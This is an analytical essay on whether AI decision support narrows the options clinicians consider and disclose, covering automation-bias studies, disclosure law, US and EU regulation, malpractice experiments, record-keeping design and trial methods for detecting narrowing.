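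Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) infer a model's priorities from its decisions. They built a set of clinician-checked ethical dilemmas in which principles such as respecting the patient's wishes and avoiding harm conflict, and reasonable physicians disagree. For example, suppose a model has to choose between treatments A and C for the carpenter, and *w* is the weight it gives to side effects. If it picks A when A's side-effect rate is 30%, *w* is below about 0.11. If it switches to C when researchers raise that rate to 50%, *w* is above 3/48, or about 0.06. Together, the two choices show that *w* is between about 0.06 and 0.11.

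Both approaches examine the model's advice, not what happens in the consulting room. A model could respond perfectly to the carpenter's values and recommend C without mentioning A. The carpenter would then lose the chance to change his mind on hearing that A offers three more points of survival.

### What trials have measured

Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested an AI-supported decision aid for people with knee arthritis in a randomised trial. Patients who used it made better-quality decisions than those given only educational material. The result is encouraging for AI that estimates how each option would turn out for a particular person. However, a decision aid is built to lay out options that its designers chose beforehand. The trial therefore cannot show what happens when an AI recommendation reaches the clinician first and influences which options she raises.

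Measures of decision quality can also miss narrowing. They typically combine how much a patient knows with how well his chosen treatment matches his values. Suppose the carpenter has *w* = 0.2, hears only about A and B, understands both and chooses B. B fits his values better than A does, so a measure based on that conversation would give him the top score, even though C would have suited him slightly better. Asking patients whether they felt involved can miss narrowing too, since he may have felt fully involved in choosing between two treatments.

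The experiments on clinicians' treatment choices were done without patients present, and the studies in Kenya and Nigeria did not measure which options clinicians discussed. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI recommendation and then counted the treatments they discussed with patients. The claim that AI narrows shared decisions is therefore an inference, and its weakest part is the assumption that AI causes clinicians to raise fewer options.

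### What doctors must disclose

UK law requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was short, which raised the chance that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk or discuss a caesarean section as a way to avoid it. The shoulders did become stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

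The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative or variant treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors therefore cannot justify silence about a material risk by showing that their colleagues would also have said nothing.

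*Montgomery* left open who decides whether an alternative treatment is reasonable. The Supreme Court answered this in 2023 in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with Neil McCulloch as a treatment for possible pericarditis, because he was not in pain when she saw him and she did not consider them appropriate. He later died. The court held that a doctor need not disclose a treatment she judges unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her judgement.

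The judges illustrated the rule with a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments. If she decides that only four are reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. She must still tell the patient about all four, not only the one she recommends.

If professional judgement decides which alternatives are reasonable, an AI recommendation that narrows a doctor's judgement may also narrow what she has to disclose to patients. Suppose a doctor would have found four treatments reasonable on her own but, after reading an AI recommendation, considers only two reasonable. If a responsible body of opinion would also have considered only those two reasonable, a patient who sues her for not mentioning the others will probably lose, even though she would have told him about them if she hadn't used the AI.

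The rule does not excuse every omission. A doctor who never thought of a treatment has not judged it unreasonable, and she may struggle to defend not mentioning it if her peers would all have offered it. Courts can also reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. Survival is so similar across the carpenter's three treatments that it would be hard to find responsible oncologists who considered B and C unreasonable. His doctor would then have to mention both whatever the AI had recommended, and it would be a poor defence that the system had suggested only A. To win a claim, the carpenter would normally also have to prove that he would have chosen differently and that doing so would have avoided harm.

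A more distant worry is that the standard could shift. The court compares a doctor with her profession, which protects patients only as long as some doctors disagree with the AI's recommendations. If most oncologists came to rely on similar models and stopped offering C, a responsible body of opinion might eventually support leaving it out. That would be proper if new evidence had shown C to be inferior, but a loss if C had disappeared only because software ranked treatments by survival.

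Other countries use different disclosure standards. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require what a reasonable physician would disclose. German law requires doctors to point out alternatives when several equally indicated and customary treatments differ substantially in their burdens, risks or chances of recovery. The carpenter's treatments might well qualify, if they count as equally indicated despite A's small survival advantage. Under a patient-based standard, a doctor's narrowed view of the options would carry less weight in court, although patients could still complain only after finding out that an option had been left out.

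### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

Sometimes the list is short before the consultation begins. The neurologist Asaithambi (2026), in *When the AI diagnosis arrives before the patient does*, describes a man who came to hospital with a diagnosis from an AI program and little interest in hearing anything else. Asaithambi accepts that the diagnosis may have been right, but was troubled that the man "had stopped wondering", which is premature closure by the patient.

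Asaithambi contrasts this with patients who have read about their symptoms and come with better questions. He cites a survey, which he does not name, in which half of physicians said that patients mention AI tools at least occasionally before a visit, but "occasionally" could mean once a year. He argues more persuasively that a 15-minute appointment leaves little time to reopen a question the patient considers settled and also deal with the original complaint.

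When a patient arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis, the doctor may consider fewer possibilities, either because she anchors on it or because the patient tells her only what fits it. If a chatbot's answer leads a man with chest pain to think he has reflux, he may describe the burning after meals in detail and forget to mention the breathlessness on the stairs. The doctor would then be reasoning well from an incomplete history. Both mechanisms are plausible, but a single anecdote cannot show how common they are.

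*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports firmer evidence from an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine. Xuhai Xu and his colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, use an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions that explained its answers in plain language. The LLM explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest changes in the study.

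If both changes start from the same baseline, they balance when 13 × (1 − *e*) = 21 × *e*, where *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, so *e* is 13/34, or about 38%. If the tool errs less often than this, the explanations would help lay people on average. But a patient who gets a wrong answer would find it more convincing because of the explanation, and has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

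The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, whereas a novice treats the explanation as part of the evidence. This helps explain why a patient and his doctor may disagree about how good the same chatbot answer is.

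Experience did not completely protect physicians from deferring to the AI. They deferred more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and LLM explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. Following correct advice also counts as deferring, so more deference does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. That may be why this result is compatible with the GPT-4 trial, in which physicians who saw the AI first scored no worse overall than those who answered first.

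A patient who opens the visit with "the AI says it's reflux" puts his doctor in a similar position, even if her clinic uses no AI. The effect could well be weaker, because hearing a patient repeat a diagnosis is less persuasive than reading a polished explanation. If he hands her his phone, the two situations are almost the same. The doctor can easily guard against this by thanking him, asking for the story from the beginning, and reading the chatbot's answer afterwards.

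Participants in Xu's study judged skin conditions but did not take part in consultations. The study therefore shows that fluent explanations can persuade lay people of a wrong diagnosis. It does not show what happens when they bring that diagnosis to a doctor, or whether the two then discuss fewer options.

### Using AI to add options and questions

Xu wants health chatbots to prepare patients for the conversation with their clinician. Patients would arrive with a summary of what they have noticed, what they have learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. For the man with chest pain, a useful summary would mention the breathlessness and include the question "Could this be anything other than reflux?" Xu also wants the AI to tell people plainly when they should not rely on its answer.

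The carpenter could benefit even more. Before his appointment, a chatbot might ask about his work and what he most wants to avoid, which would give the doctor some of what they need for team talk. He might then ask the doctor, "Is there a treatment that is less likely to leave my hands numb, and how much survival would I give up?" He could ask this without knowing C's name, and it could bring C back into the discussion even if his doctor had stopped considering it.

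Clinicians could similarly ask their own tools for every reasonable treatment, with its expected outcomes and the kind of patient who might prefer it, instead of asking "What is the best treatment?" McDougall saw a similar opportunity for software to prompt doctors and patients to talk about goals. In McDuff's experiment on diagnosis, lists were longer when the prompt asked for ten candidates, so the wording of the request may matter for treatments too.

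These uses have their own risks. If the model leaves C off its list, its comparison may still look so thorough that neither doctor nor patient asks what is missing. A list of twelve options, several of them far-fetched, could take up the whole appointment and frighten a patient who wanted guidance. Clinicians already often cite lack of time as a barrier to shared decision-making, according to Elwyn and colleagues. The doctor would still have to cut the list to the options reasonable for this patient, preferably after asking what matters to him.

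## What the medical record can and cannot show

To detect narrowing from a medical record, a reviewer would need to know which options the clinician was considering before and after seeing the AI's output.

### What to record, and when

The software must save the clinician's own list of the diagnoses, tests and treatments she is considering before it displays any advice, because a list typed afterwards may already reflect the AI's answer.

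The record needs the AI's output exactly as the clinician saw it, including the layout, the time and the model version. Running the case again a year later may not reproduce that output, because the developer may have replaced the model, and even the same version can answer differently from one run to the next. If the model produced eight diagnoses but the screen showed only three until the clinician clicked for more, she may have read only three. The software should also keep what it sent to the model, because a model given the clinician's own list of diagnoses may repeat it.

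The record should next include her list of options after she read the AI's output, with a reason for each one she dropped. Without the reasons, a reviewer cannot tell whether she dropped options too early or had good reason to rule them out. Finally, the record should include the alternatives she discussed with the patient and what he said mattered to him, because a treatment can stay on her list without ever being discussed with him.

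An invented entry for the 52-year-old man with chest pain might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | Doctor's list: reflux, muscle strain, clot in the lung. Plan: blood test for a clot. |
| 9:12 | AI output, version 4.2: reflux, muscle strain, gallstones. The model received the history and examination but not the doctor's list. |
| 9:15 | Doctor's list: reflux, muscle strain. Doctor cancels the blood test. Reason for dropping the clot: "unlikely". |
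| 9:21 | Discussed with patient: tablets to suppress stomach acid, changes to diet. Patient would rather avoid scans. |

A reviewer could infer a good deal from this. The doctor knew that a clot was possible, so a gap in her knowledge does not explain why that possibility disappeared. Between 9:10 and 9:15 the record gained no new findings about the patient, only the AI's list, which did not estimate the risk of a clot. "Unlikely" is a weak reason for cancelling the test, because a 5% chance is unlikely but still well above the testing threshold of about 1%. The model's input did not include the doctor's list, so it was not repeating her ranking when it put reflux first. Together, these points would justify calling the man back.

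The reviewer could not conclude that the AI caused the change. Doctors drop diagnoses on second thought even without AI, as the internists in McDuff's study did. The doctor may also have noticed something about the man in those five minutes and not written it down.

The remark about scans is harder to interpret. A patient who dreads scans can reasonably have a higher testing threshold, and although the cancelled test was only a blood test, a positive result would have led to a scan. But the doctor typed the remark six minutes after the cancellation, and nothing in the entry shows that the man knew a clot was possible. The time stamp doesn't show when he mentioned scans. He may have done so at 9:05, in which case his wishes could be the real reason for the cancellation, or the doctor may have recorded the remark to support a decision she had already made.

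### How the record can mislead

Clinicians often write their notes after making a decision, sometimes hours later. By then they know what they prescribed and perhaps the test results, and they may sincerely remember a tidier line of reasoning than the one they followed. If they wait until the end of the day to list the diagnoses they considered before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, the first list may be little more than a copy of the second.

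A doctor may also fill in a list of possible diagnoses only because the software requires one. Suppose a clinic's template inserts "clot considered" into every note about chest pain, and its doctors actually consider a clot in 120 of 200 such patients during a period without AI, but in only 90 of 200 during a period with it. The notes would mention a clot for all 200 patients in both periods, so an audit of the notes would find no change.

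Requiring a doctor to list possible diagnoses can change the reasoning the list is meant to record, even if she fills it in honestly. If she has to name three before she can open the AI's answer, she may think of a clot only because of that requirement. This is good for the patient, but it means that a clinic that requires these lists may have less premature closure than one that doesn't. Its records would then show only how doctors reason when they have to write a list.

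A worse design requires a reason only when the clinician disagrees with the AI. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day, disagrees with the AI about six of them, and needs a minute to explain herself each time. She could save those six minutes by agreeing, which gives her a small but constant reason to agree on a busy afternoon. The clinic also learns nothing about her reasoning at the other 24 visits, where false confirmation would occur. If the software instead required reasons at six visits chosen at random, she would still spend six minutes a day explaining herself, but she could not avoid it by agreeing. About five of the six explanations would come from visits where she and the AI agreed.

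Some prompts at the point of disagreement may still help. In Liu and Wu's experiment, diagnoses were better after a reminder of responsibility appeared at that moment. But such a reminder takes only a second to read, unlike a box that the clinician must fill in before continuing.

Supervision can also distort records, and Penda's ranking of clinicians on unresolved red alerts may have done so. If a clinic ranked doctors by the length of their differential diagnoses, they would probably write longer ones, whether or not they reasoned more carefully.

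### Notes that an AI drafts

Many clinicians now use AI tools, often called ambient scribes, to draft the note from a recording of the visit, then correct and sign the draft. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether these tools keep, drop or invent the differential diagnosis, so what follows is reasoning about how they work.

A scribe can work only from what people say aloud. Doctors do much of their diagnostic thinking silently, and some avoid mentioning a frightening disease until they have grounds to. If the man's doctor considers a clot, checks his calves for swelling and moves on without comment, the draft may mention the calves but has no basis for mentioning the clot. A summary can also leave out a diagnosis that the doctor did mention. For example, "I don't think this is a clot, but let's do a blood test to be safe" could become "blood test ordered".

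Invented reasoning would be more troublesome. Language models learn what notes usually look like, and notes about chest pain often include a statement that the doctor considered a clot and thought it unlikely. A model might add that statement to the note for a visit where nobody considered a clot. A doctor skimming the draft between patients could easily sign it, and a reviewer would then have a record of reasoning that never took place.

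The draft can also work as a suggestion. If the doctor is still undecided and the draft's assessment reads "likely reflux", she has received an AI diagnosis presented as a transcript. She may be less wary of it than of openly labeled advice from a tool, because she takes it to be a summary of her own words.

Researchers could check much of this with scripted visits in which the doctor mentions exactly four diagnoses, then count how many of the four appear in the draft and whether it adds any others. To learn which diagnoses doctors considered but didn't mention, researchers would have to ask real doctors to list them right after the visit, before the draft appears.

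### What the rules require

The main US and EU rules on medical AI mostly cover what the software displays and what its developer discloses. None of them requires a record of the alternatives a clinician considered.

A passage in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in September 2022, dealt with something close to narrowing. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The third is that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and the fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for them. FDA interpreted the third criterion to allow a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single specific diagnosis or treatment. It reasoned that automation bias may be more likely with a single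 answer than with a list, because the user is more likely to accept the answer without taking other information into account. It also counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output.

FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single output in January 2026. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), as reissued on 29 January, such software still fails the third criterion. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for medical devices. The guidance no longer includes the warning about single answers, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. It still has a general passage on automation bias, but this now comes under the fourth criterion and emphasises urgent decisions.

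One of FDA's examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may present several diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA gives no number for that phrase, and it does not define "clinically appropriate" either, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. For the man with chest pain, a developer might consider a 5% chance of a clot improbable enough to leave out, which would be a mistake for the reason shown in the threshold calculation.

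When the software shows only one diagnosis, such as "reflux", neither the doctor nor a later reviewer can tell whether it put the risk of a clot at 5% or 0.05%. The old rule gave developers a reason to show more than one diagnosis, though it did not guarantee that a clot would be among them.

The new policy has some merit, because sometimes only one answer is reasonable and adding far-fetched alternatives wastes the clinician's attention. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees a potential benefit in simpler outputs, and notes that FDA can withdraw its leniency from a product or a whole category of products if it decides controls are necessary. Software for urgent decisions gets no such leniency, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for developers, lists among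 regulated devices a tool that looks for possible heart attacks in electrocardiogram reports and blood tests. FDA might therefore regulate a tool that checked the man for a heart attack, but not one that suggested reflux at a routine appointment.

FDA's nonbinding guidance is about the software. FDA recommends that the output alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data, which could help if, for example, nobody had entered the man's oxygen level. The guidance contains no recommendation to save her list.

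Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets rules for the electronic record itself and oversees the certification of record software. Until recently, certified software had to support "model cards", which describe how a decision-support tool was designed and tested. On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, known as HTI-5, that removes this requirement from 28 December, along with a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC made the change partly because developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

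A model card contains nothing about individual patients, so the repeal does not remove any record of alternatives. But the repeal does make it harder for a reviewer who finds "version 4.2" in an entry to look up how well that version performed. Hospitals can still negotiate for that information. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the removed capabilities will probably depend on contracts from now on.

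HTI-5 keeps one requirement that resembles a log. Certified software must let users give feedback on decision support and must make the data available for export. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum contents as the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. From such data a hospital could learn that a certain doctor had dismissed a certain reminder. But the requirement covers only "evidence-based" support, such as a reminder drawn from a guideline. It excludes "predictive" tools, which learn from data, and an LLM that suggests diagnoses would most naturally count as predictive. Clinicians also don't have to give feedback, since the software only has to allow it. The minimum contents don't include what else the clinician had considered.

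The EU AI Act goes furthest in requiring logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers and organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override that output.

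These logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system, so they might well contain the 9:12 line of the invented entry, but neither article requires the lines at 9:10 and 9:15. Six months is also short, since a patient may not discover a missed diagnosis for years. Awareness may be a weak remedy for automation bias, given how the physicians in the Pakistani trial performed when given flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

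These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### The pull of liability

The fear of a lawsuit may influence clinicians more than any of these rules. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied how AI affects blame in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. For the brain bleed, the results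 were:

| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The chest case involved a fatal lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Telling participants the AI's error rate also made them more lenient when the AI and the radiologist had disagreed.

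If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, it will flag 19 scans with a bleed and 49 without one, so 72% of its flags will be false. A radiologist who overrules a flag will therefore usually be right, but a juror who hears only that the AI was right this time would probably not realize this. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

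Participants in the experiment judged from a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They also knew in every case that the radiologist had been wrong, and hindsight makes people see more faults in the same reasoning.

If real jurors react similarly, missing something the AI flagged becomes legally riskier for doctors, while missing something the AI also missed is no riskier than it would have been without AI, and perhaps slightly less risky. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to follow up whatever the AI flags, but no additional reason to look for what it leaves out. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order scans mainly to protect themselves. In the invented example, a radiologist who ordered a follow-up for every flag would order 49 unnecessary ones to find 19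 bleeds. Doctors could order more tests than before while considering fewer possibilities of their own.

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI's alert, and in the other he read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

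The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the procedure alone. The 53% is close to the just over 56% from the first experiment, in which nobody mentioned AI. The samples differ, but reading twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame that comes with overruling an AI. Committing to a first reading has not clearly made diagnoses more accurate, so its legal benefit may be larger than its medical one. It also takes time, and a radiologist who benefits mainly from having a first reading to show has a reason to do it quickly.

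### Whether logs protect clinicians or expose them

Suppose the man with chest pain dies of a clot and his family sues. If the note contains only "reflux" and the prescription, their lawyer has to argue that a competent doctor would have thought of a clot. The doctor can reply that she did think of it and had grounds to rule it out, which would be hard to disprove. With the full entry, the lawyer can show that she suspected a clot at 9:10, read the AI's list at 9:12 and cancelled the test at 9:15, giving only "unlikely" as her reason.

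Now suppose the 9:15 line reads: "Explained that there is about a 5% chance of a clot. Patient understands that it could be fatal and declines testing." The log now protects her, because it shows that she kept the clot in mind and told the patient about it. Doctors must disclose reasonable alternatives anyway. Whether a log helps or hurts a clinician therefore depends on whether she can explain her changes of mind, which seems fair to patients. But doctors don't know in advance which patients will sue, and they know that anything they write may be read out in court.

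A cautious doctor could respond by leaving the clot off her first list unless she was already sure she would test for it. Her lists before and after the AI's output would then match, and the record would show no narrowing even if it happened every day. Another doctor might keep the clot on both lists and do nothing about it. Either habit would make the record useless for detecting narrowing.

The AI's part of the log can also hurt or help the doctor. It would prove that the software had flagged something she rejected, which counted against the radiologists in the experiments, or that the software had missed the disease as well. Her lawyer could use the version number to look for the tool's error rate, which made the mock jurors more lenient. But with the model-card requirement gone, the hospital may have to rely on its contract with the developer to get that rate.

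Hospitals could keep the before-and-after lists outside the patient's chart, in a file for safety reviews. US law shields some such records from use in lawsuits, and clinicians would probably fill them in more honestly. But an injured patient might then never learn that his doctor had once suspected the right disease.

Lawmakers could also directly reduce doctors' fear of liability. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. Doctors with that protection might record their doubts more freely, but they might also question the AI less. Liu and Wu's results for shared responsibility are weak evidence of that risk.

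## Tests that could detect narrowing

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI tool makes its doctors consider fewer options can begin with vignettes, which put no patient at risk. The most informative design is a randomised crossover, in which every doctor works under every condition, so researchers can compare each doctor's results across conditions. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory give the same precision as a trial with separate groups and twice as many people.

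### Three conditions for every doctor

Suppose the hospital recruits 25 doctors and writes 12 vignettes. A panel first agrees which diagnoses, tests and treatments are reasonable in each vignette, and which diagnoses would be dangerous to miss. The hospital divides the vignettes into three sets of four, matched as closely as possible for difficulty, and assigns the doctors at random to three groups:

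| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | Correct AI | Wrong AI |
| Group B | Correct AI | Wrong AI | No AI |
| Group C | Wrong AI | No AI | Correct AI |

Every set of vignettes appears in all three conditions, so if one set is harder than the others, nobody will mistake that for an effect of the AI. Each doctor sees her 12 vignettes in random order, because people learn and tire as they go.

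For each vignette, the physician lists every diagnosis she is considering and the tests and treatments she would want. The answer sheet must not limit how many she can enter. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, gave 22 physicians in Japan 16 vignettes, with two minutes and three spaces for diagnoses on each. Half of the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI, which included the correct one in eight of the 16 vignettes. Physicians filled 93% of the spaces with the AI list and 92% without it, but the three-space limit left little room for the number of diagnoses to change.

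Physicians who saw the AI's list did write different diagnoses. Of their diagnoses, 70% were on the list, compared with 55% for physicians who had not seen it. The gap was wider for third-ranked diagnoses (62% against 43%) than for top-ranked ones (80% against 70%), so the AI seems to have influenced physicians' alternatives more than their first choices.

No published experiment appears to have combined the three conditions with a list of diagnoses of unlimited length. Jabbour and colleagues came closest, but their clinicians judged a fixed set of diagnoses instead of writing their own lists.

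### Scoring the lists

The main scores are the number of reasonable diagnoses on each list, whether the list includes the correct and the dangerous ones, and whether the doctor would test for a dangerous disease whose probability is above its testing threshold. A separate score measures how often the doctor follows wrong advice by ranking the planted diagnosis first. This design cannot show whether the AI changed the doctor's mind, because she answers each vignette only once. Measuring that would require her to answer before and after seeing the AI's output.

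Researchers who collect doctors' answers before and after showing them AI recommendations should count removals as well as additions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations and revised their plans. Their adherence to guidelines rose to 70%, mainly because they added tests, treatments, counselling and referrals, and few of the additions were inappropriate. A guideline score can fail to reflect narrowing if a doctor adds a recommended referral but drops a reasonable treatment that the guideline doesn't mention.

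Raters should not know which condition each list came from, and a list's length can reveal this. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE's differentials with those of primary care clinicians. Because AMIE's lists tended to be longer, the study cut both lists for each patient to the same length. It also asked the raters to guess the source. They were right 59% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 69%), so they may have done no better than chance.

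Cutting the lists is sensible for comparing quality, but it would erase the difference that a test for narrowing is meant to detect. The hospital could instead pool all the diagnoses written for a vignette, remove duplicates and have raters judge them one at a time. A computer would then count how many of the reasonable diagnoses each doctor had listed. Raters should also finish before they learn what was wrong with the patient. *SymptomAI* (2026) released its rating questions in batches so that clinicians answered some of them before seeing the patient's diagnosis.

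### Carry-over and repeated answers

AI advice on one vignette can affect a doctor's answer to the next. She may become warier after catching an error. If she has just seen ten AI diagnoses, she may also write a longer list in the next case, where she has no AI, and this would distort the baseline.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 vignettes in sequence and told them after each one whether the AI had been right. Clinicians who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more, by about a quarter of a point for each extra point on a seven-point scale. A hospital running a test can reduce this carry-over of trust by giving no feedback until the end. It can also check for carry-over by having doctors answer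 some vignettes without AI, then comparing their answers right after a vignette with AI to their answers right after one without.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for the lists themselves, because clinicians in the same experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

With 25 doctors and four vignettes per condition, the hospital gets 100 answers in each condition, but they are not 100 independent observations. A doctor who thinks of clots in one case will tend to think of them in others. If the correlation between two answers from the same doctor is 0.2, the 100 answers carry about as much information as

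100 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2) = 62.5

independent ones. For a result of 70%, the margin of error grows from about 9 points to about 11.

Comparing each doctor with herself removes differences in general ability, but doctors also differ in how readily they defer to AI. Five very trusting doctors, with 20 answers given after wrong advice between them, could alone produce a drop of 18 in 100. One planted error may also be much more persuasive than another. Choudhury and colleagues used a statistical model that suits this design because it allows for variation between both clinicians and vignettes. Harada and colleagues compared 490 diagnoses with 485 as if each came from a different person, although only 11 physicians had written each group's answers. The confidence interval (9 to 21 points) for their finding that the AI list changed the content of physicians' lists is therefore too narrow.

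### An average gain that hides a loss

Suppose the hospital's crossover gives these invented results:

| | No AI | Correct AI | Wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that include the correct diagnosis, out of 100 | 70 | 88 | 52 |
| Average number of reasonable diagnoses on the list | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Correct advice adds 18 points and wrong advice takes away 18. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the net gain is

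0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 18 = 14.4 points.

A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see it rise from 70% to 84.4% and might miss the harm done when the AI errs. In those cases, the correct diagnosis is missing from 18 more lists in every 100. Among 1,000 patients, about 162 gain from the tool and 18 lose. The losses would have to be nine times as serious as the gains, on average, to cancel them out. This is possible if the AI's errors fall mainly on serious conditions such as blood clots and its help goes mainly to patients with minor illnesses.

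In the second row, doctors list one fewer reasonable diagnosis even when the advice is correct. Measuring accuracy would miss this narrowing because it involves no error. If the values in that row had been 4.0 in all three columns, wrong advice would have made the lists less accurate but no narrower.

Half of the AI's advice in this test was wrong, so the 52 could be too optimistic for a tool that is wrong in only one case in ten.

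Real experiments show the same pattern of gains and losses. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' overall accuracy rose from 63% to 65% after they saw AI advice. It rose by about 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was wrong.

Without a no-AI condition, researchers can badly misjudge the harm from wrong AI predictions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, pathologists' final diagnosis matched a wrong AI prediction in 93 of 120 observations, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without AI. In only 12 had they gone from right to wrong.

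Even comparing clinicians' answers before and after they see the AI's answer can overstate how often they accept a wrong AI diagnosis. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so at most 13 of the changes came from accepting a wrong AI diagnosis.

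A developer could use the same vignettes to test a remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with AI, and with an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians' accuracy was 63% alone, 53% with AI, and 62% when doubtful predictions were withheld. Withholding predictions recovered most of the loss, but it also led clinicians to miss more conditions, possibly because some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

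### Switching the AI off in live care

Doctors may behave differently on a busy afternoon than they do with vignettes, so a hospital could next switch the tool off for short periods. Others have already done this, though not to look for narrowing. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in emergency departments and minor injury units at four NHS trusts in England. Each site alternates months with and without fracture-detection software for six months. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a department that alternated days with and without the system.

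If the allocation strictly alternates by day, staff can predict it and might save a puzzling case for the next day. The trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* avoided this by randomising clinic days and telling staff the day's allocation only just before the clinic opened.

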